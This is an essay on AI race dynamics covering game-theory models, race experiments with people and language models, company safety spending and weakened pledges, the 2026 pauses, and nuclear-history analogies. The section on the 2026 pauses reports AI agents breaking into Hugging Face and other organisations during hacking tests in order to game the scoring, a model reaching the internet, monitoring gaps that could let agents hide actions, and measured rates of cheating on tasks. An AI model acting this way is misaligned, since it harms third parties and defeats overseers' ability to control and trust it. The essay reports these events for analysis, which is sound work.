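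A limit on resources, such as a cap on computing power, would help in a race among many firms but could do harm in a race among few. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety. Past the critical number of firms, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. To know which case applies to the handful of frontier developers in 2026, a regulator would need to know how likely a disaster is and how much each firm would lose in one, and people disagree enormously about the likelihood. Dziuda prefers that governments limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

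According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In a prisoner's dilemma, the competitors would take advantage of the firm instead. The commitment must be credible because rivals have no reason to slow down if the firm can quietly go back on its promise. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company may ask for regulation in its own interest, since a rule that binds every firm relieves it of the pressure to match its rivals' risks.

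The fourth policy is a public project, in which a government builds AGI itself and puts safety ahead of speed. Adding a competitor would normally make the race worse, but this one would be more cautious than the others, so it would offer a safer route to AGI and could encourage private firms to take more care. Governments might not run such a project cautiously, though, because a project meant to beat another country would be under the same pressure as a company, and probably more.

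### Does safety always slow a developer down?

All of this assumes that safety uses up something a developer needs to win. Armstrong and his co-authors subtract safety from a team's score. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors take it out of a fixed budget. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the older of these two models, says explicitly that higher safety requires costly technical standards and so slows a firm's development of transformative AI.

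Precautions that customers reward are an exception. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, they would add to a team's score, so a developer would take them voluntarily. The race would threaten only the precautions that slow a developer down or reduce its sales. The models are therefore more useful for predicting which precautions developers will cut than how much safety there will be overall.

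Other simplifications matter too:

- Developers in both models agree about how dangerous their AI is. In reality, the most optimistic developer may think that it is taking no great risk. It would then cut safety without being trapped by anybody, and persuading it of the danger would do more good than changing the rules of the race.
- Developers don't talk to each other or sign agreements. Askell and colleagues wrote mainly about ways for companies to do that, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about when such restraint can last.
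- In *Racing to the Precipice*, complete safety is possible if a team is willing to pay for it. If nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, even a lone developer with no rivals could cause a disaster.
- The race happens once. Real companies launch many models, see what goes wrong and can change course, at least as long as the accidents are small enough to survive.

Nobody has measured enmity, the weight of capability or the critical number of firms for the real industry, so the 50% and 80% above are not forecasts. But the models do show that fear of a disaster isn't enough to make a developer careful, and that the result depends on a few features of the race that could in principle be changed.

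### What people did in a simulated race

A theory about what rational developers would do might not predict how people behave. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested it with an online experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the decisions of 338 participants, who played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

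In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them.

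The winner could then lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was a maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. For example, a winner who played unsafe half the time under a 60% maximum had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. The loser faced no such risk and kept what it had earned during the rounds.

Before collecting data, the two researchers publicly registered their predictions so they couldn't choose a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely under a 90% maximum than under a 60% one, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a separate task, to influence how often they played unsafe. But the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, and participants' taste for risk didn't predict their choices.

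The similarity between those groups is surprising because their incentives were quite different. In a simplified version of the game, always playing unsafe is a stable strategy when the maximum risk is 60%, but at 90% the only stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival. People facing the higher risk therefore had good reason to be more careful, but on average they weren't. The size of the risk did have some effect, though. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the group with a 10% maximum, and it played unsafe more often than either of the others, by a small to moderate amount.

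They then looked through the data for other patterns and found that people responded to their rivals' moves. For a player who was roughly level with a rival and had just played safe, the chance of playing unsafe next rose from 50% to about 65% if the rival had just played unsafe. People who started with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But that result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves. For players who had just been unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

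Even the evidence that players respond to a rival's last move is weaker than it looks. Two players who were both reckless from the start would seem to be copying each other even if neither was paying attention. In the analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the chance of a player making an unsafe move rose from 50% to only about 57% after a rival's unsafe move, just short of statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these patterns as associations, not as proof of cause and effect.

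The design also leaves out the most important part of the theory, a disaster that hits everyone, including people who were careful. In the experiment, players who took risks endangered only their own winnings. Every participant also had a rival, so without a group playing alone for comparison, the experiment can't show that competition made people less safe. To test that, researchers could have some people develop the technology alone and others against a rival, with a setback that wiped out both players' earnings. The participants were also ordinary people recruited online, 44% of them from South Africa, playing for small sums in a game that was over within minutes. A company's board has lawyers, safety staff and months to think, though it also has far more to lose by coming second.

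### The same race played by language models

Language models can play thousands of such races cheaply, which would make them useful stand-ins if they behaved as people do. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave seven of them the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% to 83%:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
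|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it played differently from people in other ways. Pham and colleagues found that a rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next but a very poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano would do. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it was far more sensitive to the stated risk than the human players. Individual people also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of a single model did.

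The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither rate rose steadily as players were added. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures can't settle the disagreement between Polborn and Armstrong over whether extra rivals make things worse.

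It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and his co-authors gave a thorough comprehension test to a smaller model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a new move only 22% of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q could change its choices, even under the same rules.

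The instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers told each model in some races that the executive it was playing was cautious, and in others that the executive was bold. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a measured taste for risk had made almost no difference. A company that let AI agents make such decisions would therefore strongly influence how much risk they took through the way it described their job. However, these races are very weak evidence about human developers.

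### What role-playing games can add

Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, lets participants explore how AI might develop and shows them the catastrophic risks that could follow. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), an elicitation expert questioned the game's three senior facilitators about what they had learned from running it. The facilitators described AI races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial to avoiding a catastrophe.

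A game like this can include much that a two-button experiment leaves out, such as negotiation, bluffing and misunderstanding. It may also reveal a strategy that no modeller had thought of. But the designers built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so the dangerous races that players get into are to some extent a product of the design. The conclusions also come from the memories of three people who ran the sessions, and no comparison group played under different rules. Running the same scenario many times, changing only the number of rivals or how visible their progress is, would make the game a proper test of the models.

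## Has competition lowered safety investment at AI companies?

The race models predict that developers will cut precautions that slow them down or cost them sales. Outsiders can only partly test this prediction, because no frontier developer regularly publishes its safety spending, the size of its safety staff or how long it tests each model. Their evidence is one company's estimate for a single week, some counts of research papers, and a longer record of promises that companies made and later changed.

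### What companies disclose about spending

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI systems took about 12%. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing went to safety monitoring, which looks like a mix-up of the two figures.

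The 6% leaves out the computing that serves customers, so safety's share of the company's total computing could be quite different. The figure also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count that work either way. Because there is no comparable figure for an earlier year, outsiders can't tell whether the share is rising or falling. Anthropic did say in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. This hints that rivalry affects how the company uses its resources, but it didn't say which numbers would change or by how much.

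A safety budget can grow quickly and still become a smaller part of total spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the 2023 money went to safety, or about $87 million, and that the share today is 5% of nearly $40 billion a year, or about $2 billion. The safety budget would have grown 23-fold while its share fell by three-quarters. Researchers could run far more experiments with $2 billion, but they would also have much more powerful models to examine and far more copies of them to monitor.

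The effect of extra safety computing also depends on where it comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking computing for safety from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety researchers more time to learn. In Gan's baseline calculation, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. Those percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but the results suggest that a lab could raise a figure like Anthropic's 6% by giving up sales, without falling behind technically.

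For other companies, outsiders have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing five leading developers use for research and for serving customers, but they don't separate out safety. Companies also seem to be disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of what developers make public, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers found that companies were disclosing less about the computing they used. The researchers had also changed the criteria and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall.

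### Counting research papers

Finke tried to get around this secrecy by looking at what companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), he collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. He used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but clearly fell at Anthropic.

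The fall at Anthropic may not mean much. Commenters on Finke's study pointed out that it left out Anthropic's alignment blog, where the company publishes a lot of its safety research. Another commenter objected that leading labs rarely publish their work on making language models more capable, so safety's share of published research is a poor measure of its share of all research. Competition could even raise the published share. If a company stops publishing its capability work so that rivals can't copy it, safety makes up more of what it still publishes, even if the company does no more safety research than before.

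Safety research has grown very fast across machine learning. At the three main conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 of 2,701), 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979, not counting NeurIPS). A language model classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract to produce these figures, separating safety from related subjects such as fairness and factual accuracy. The largest safety topic was interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 657 papers. Only nine papers were about control, the study of how to keep a model from doing harm even if it can't be trusted.

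Most of this growth came from outside the AI companies and the established safety organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 involved a known safety organisation, company or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Over the whole period, DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 safety papers, OpenAI's to 74 and Anthropic's to 51. The growth is good for the field, but companies could have been spending a shrinking share of their own money on safety throughout the period.

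### Promises that became conditions

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to working out how to control superintelligence. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, as its spending on computing has, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

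The team that was supposed to use this computing power lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the 20%.

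In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both could be right. A company can run thousands of automated tests overnight, but testers need time to look for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of yet.

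That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI may now relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

Clauses that let an AI company loosen its safeguards after a rival's careless launch have some logic. If the rival has already given hackers a powerful tool, withholding a similar one protects fewer people. But once several companies have such clauses, one careless launch can lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

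Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leads at the frontier typically last about seven weeks, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead is weak.

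Company policies still constrain some launches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for a model at that level. The company began releasing the model on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

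### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has graded companies' safety practices since 2024. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it surveyed nine companies and collected evidence on them up to 3 June, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in whichever of six areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

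| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The three leaders' scores barely changed during half a year of fierce competition. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer, so we can't conclude anything from changes this small. Scores fell more among lower-ranked companies. xAI lost about half a point, but it had also stopped answering the survey, and companies that disclose less tend to get lower grades whatever they do in private. The institute warns that it can't verify companies' claims.

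The reviewers were much harsher about pledges, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its safety advisers and for finishing outside testing of a model only after staff had been using it widely.

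Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now planned to release systems even if they were demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the policies do, because a clause that allows a company to relax its safeguards isn't a plan to relax them. Such a clause does remove a reason to expect restraint.

Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that Russell and several other reviewers were already well known for their worries about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. That complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

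Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment and for an AI bill it drafted. Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded by listing choices that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology questions, delaying Mythos, refusing the Pentagon's terms and not selling to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had been expensive but thought other considerations had forced some of them on Anthropic. A company can thus drop a general promise to pause and still accept losses in particular cases, though outsiders can't count on it to do so again.

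### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used stolen passwords and a previously unknown flaw to break into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

Other companies soon found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model in August. Google disclosed in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, that Gemini had got into three companies in May.

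In response, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of its own work without waiting for the other to do the same. The table includes two rows on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
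| Anthropic | External hacking tests and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer | The break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI | Most training and testing of its best models | About a week, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out on 17 November | Failed safety tests |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei |

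The companies sometimes disagreed about how serious the situation was. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August and that Anthropic saw no need for one of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted hacking tests and riskier training.

OpenAI's second pause followed a configuration error that had let a research model reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the error to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India had put it on 20 September. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws the agents found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also cut off internet access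 for training. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, later reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

In the clearest case of a company giving up a launch, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. Some of those faults would have bothered paying customers, so OpenAI also had some commercial reason to cancel.

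Anthropic's delay in November is more unusual because nothing had gone wrong. Amodei said he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models can help research their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

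### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI said that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs. Where that applies, the same chips do about 17% less work. This reduction will probably continue after the pauses end, since it lasts for as long as the company keeps the monitoring.

By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in its place, OpenAI delayed its launch by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have released the first model. By mid-November OpenAI had also put off its stock market listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In September Reuters had reported that it was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. AI shares fell over the same period, so the pauses may have had little to do with the lower valuation.

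Rivals didn't wait. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Google announced a workplace agent a day later, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. It is much less clear that the pauses gained them customers. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, which included OpenAI's August pause, than in the second, before any of the pauses. If many customers had left OpenAI, one might expect Anthropic's growth to have sped up, though a pause in training wouldn't affect sales until later.

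When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that the AI safety company Gray Swan then tested Astra in 25 scenarios designed to tempt models into gaming a task. Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model Gray Swan tested. Without the same test on GPT-6.1, we can't tell whether the extra weeks lowered that rate. But OpenAI seems to have stayed competitive despite holding back a model.

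Anthropic's restraint delayed launches as well as training. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News. He added that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic had completed its record share sale less than two weeks earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and a company with less cash might not have shown the same restraint.

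### How much of this was competition?

Competition's influence is easiest to see in the clauses that mention rivals. If a company had only decided that its models were less dangerous than it once feared, it could have lowered its safeguards without mentioning competitors.

Even so, Anthropic may have had another reason to drop its pause pledge, because its models had become too good for many of its tests. If a company can't tell whether it has crossed a line, it has a reason not to promise to stop there, with or without rivals. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to be of much use. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers.

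There is stronger reason to doubt that competition caused OpenAI to break its compute pledge. ChatGPT's success meant that customers wanted all the computing power OpenAI could find, and a monopoly would have wanted to serve them too. OpenAI's leaders were also divided. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but Altman was back within days. A change in priorities seems at least as good an explanation as pressure from other labs.

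The Financial Times' sources, who were close to the work, blamed competition for the shorter testing times. They could see the rush but might not have known why executives set the dates they did. Automation probably explains some of the change, as OpenAI says, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

Competition didn't ease between July and November, so the pauses must have had another cause. The obvious one is that the companies now took the danger more seriously. They also had selfish reasons to act, because a developer whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. One would expect a competitive company to take precautions against harms that it would suffer itself. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, although Amodei was also campaigning for laws that would slow his competitors.

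Companies facing much the same competition also behave very differently. On Gray Swan's test of cheating, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Anthropic's grade on the AI Safety Index was four times xAI's. A good part of the gap between the two companies must therefore come from their leaders' choices, their skill or their customers' demands.

Separating these causes would take records that companies already have or could easily keep:

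- the launch date planned for each model before any rival's announcement, the actual date, and the time spent on testing
- safety's share of staff and computing each quarter, under definitions that don't change
- the company's own estimate of a model's risks, written down before it decides when to launch
- the reasons managers gave whenever they shortened a test or waived a safeguard

If competition is reducing safety testing, companies should test for less time after a rival's surprise launch, even when their estimate of the risk hasn't changed, and for longer when they are comfortably ahead. If companies are testing less because they have become less worried, their risk estimates should fall first, and testing should shrink even for models with no close competitor. If cuts follow a new chief executive or budget and continue regardless of what rivals do, that would suggest the company's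 priorities have changed.

Anthropic has said that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor measures like the 6%, and OpenAI has promised evaluators similar access. The evaluators could collect these records without publishing commercial secrets. If OpenAI kept launching its main models at the rate it did in early 2026, they could compare eight to ten launches a year from that company alone.

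## What does nuclear history show, and how much of it applies to AI?

Governments have declassified many of their nuclear intelligence estimates, budgets and advisers' reports from the 1940s to 1960s, so researchers can compare what people feared about a rival with what the rival was doing at the time. Outsiders can't yet read the memos in which AI companies decide whether to keep testing or launch sooner to keep up with a rival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

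### The race against a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium research might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard had drafted much of the letter because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Einstein (1939) had little evidence of a German project. He mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and that a senior official's son was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work on uranium.

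The fear was still reasonable, since German chemists had been the first to split the uranium atom. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists were as good as his own.

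That same month, Germany decided not to try to build a bomb. According to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. According to Physics Today's *The Elusive Truth of Farm Hall*, the historian Mark Walker also thinks timing was the main reason. He found no conspiracy among German scientists to keep the bomb from Hitler.

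The United States moved from research to production. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.89 billion from 1942 to 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and employed roughly half a million people. Most of the money paid for the huge plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

Evidence that the United States was not in a race with Germany for the atomic bomb reached Washington slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while real doubts remained. In February the Secretary of War told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he spoke of it in the past tense. In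 November the scientific leader of an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The work continued anyway, and the first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the colleagues who shared his doubts most often stayed because of scientific curiosity. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others were afraid of damaging their careers. He also remembers Groves, the head of the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this about 40 years later and admitted that he might not have the exact words. If he had the meaning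 right, Groves already saw the Soviets as the main rival before anyone was sure that Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb.

Belfield thinks the scientists' fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That is speculative, because the United States might well have started a crash programme after the war, when it faced Stalin. It is much clearer that nobody had decided beforehand what evidence about Germany would be enough to end the project. A government hurrying towards AGI because of China could avoid that mistake by writing down what evidence about China would be enough for it to slow down, and then continuing to look for that evidence.

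Stopping would be harder with AI, though. Roosevelt could have ended the Manhattan Project with one order, because the government owned everything and had no customers. If China gave up on AGI, American companies would still compete with each other and have products to sell. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of national output in its peak year, and Belfield estimated that the same share of today's economy would be roughly $84 billion a year. Four American technology companies expect to invest more than eight times that amount in 2026, and most of their spending would probably continue without any foreign rival.

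The project's secrecy also failed. Soviet spies copied so much that the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, only four years after the Americans. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz discusses, concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build something powerful, because even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind and there would be little time for that research. Theft is probably a bigger problem for AI than for the bomb. The Soviets still had to build their own reactors and plants after stealing the designs, whereas someone who steals a trained model only needs chips to run it.

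### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led American officials to seek a stronger weapon. The "Super", or hydrogen bomb, would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a much more powerful reaction. In a report reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the US Atomic Energy Commission said the bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The commission usually decided which weapons to develop, but it thought the president should decide on this one.

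The commission's scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. None of the eight who attended supported a high-priority programme, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They didn't oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report recommended making atomic bombs available for battlefield use and looking into ways to produce more material for them (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

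Six of the advisers thought the United States should promise never to build a Super. Its explosive power had no upper limit, since engineers could keep adding cheap fuel, and the six feared it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise. They believed the United States could probably detect a rival's test from a distance, so a country would find it hard to break the pledge unnoticed, even without inspectors.

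The majority argued that building the Super wouldn't deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could strike back just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Their argument therefore didn't rely on Soviet restraint. In the terms of the RAND model, they thought coming second (*B*) was not much worse than coming first (*A*).

President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, after asking whether the Soviets could build such a bomb and concluding that they could. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, with a force of about ten megatons, nearly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller device that used some of the same fuel, and in 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb.

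Herbert York concluded a quarter of a century later, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the advisers had been basically correct. He had been the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, so he wasn't naturally inclined to oppose the bomb. The advisers did underestimate the Soviets. They thought the Soviets might well need more than a decade to build a hydrogen bomb, but it took them six years. Soviet physicists had also started work on one before Truman's decision, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But by the end of 1952 the United States had more than 800 nuclear weapons, and that November it tested an atomic bomb of half a megaton. The United States could have destroyed Soviet cities without a hydrogen bomb, so the advisers' main argument holds up even if the Soviets would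 never have agreed to stop.

Support for restraint weakened once the hydrogen bomb looked easier to build. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets were bound to build one eventually, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Teller had already written to Fermi in October 1945 that if the weapon was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years.

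The advisers' question about how bad second place would be is also worth asking about AI. But their proposal was more practical than any similar one for AI, for two reasons. First, a country had to set off a hydrogen bomb to be sure it worked, and other countries would notice, while a developer can train and test a dangerous model inside an ordinary data centre. Second, the advisers could say that the hydrogen bomb had no known use outside war, while giving up advanced AI could also mean giving up new medicines.

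### Four missiles instead of hundreds

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The rocket that carried it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later the Gaither Report, prepared for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. American officials feared that a surprise attack with enough missiles could destroy most of their bombers on the ground.

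Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, described the scare in a memoir that Belfield quotes. In the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he didn't think he would live to collect.

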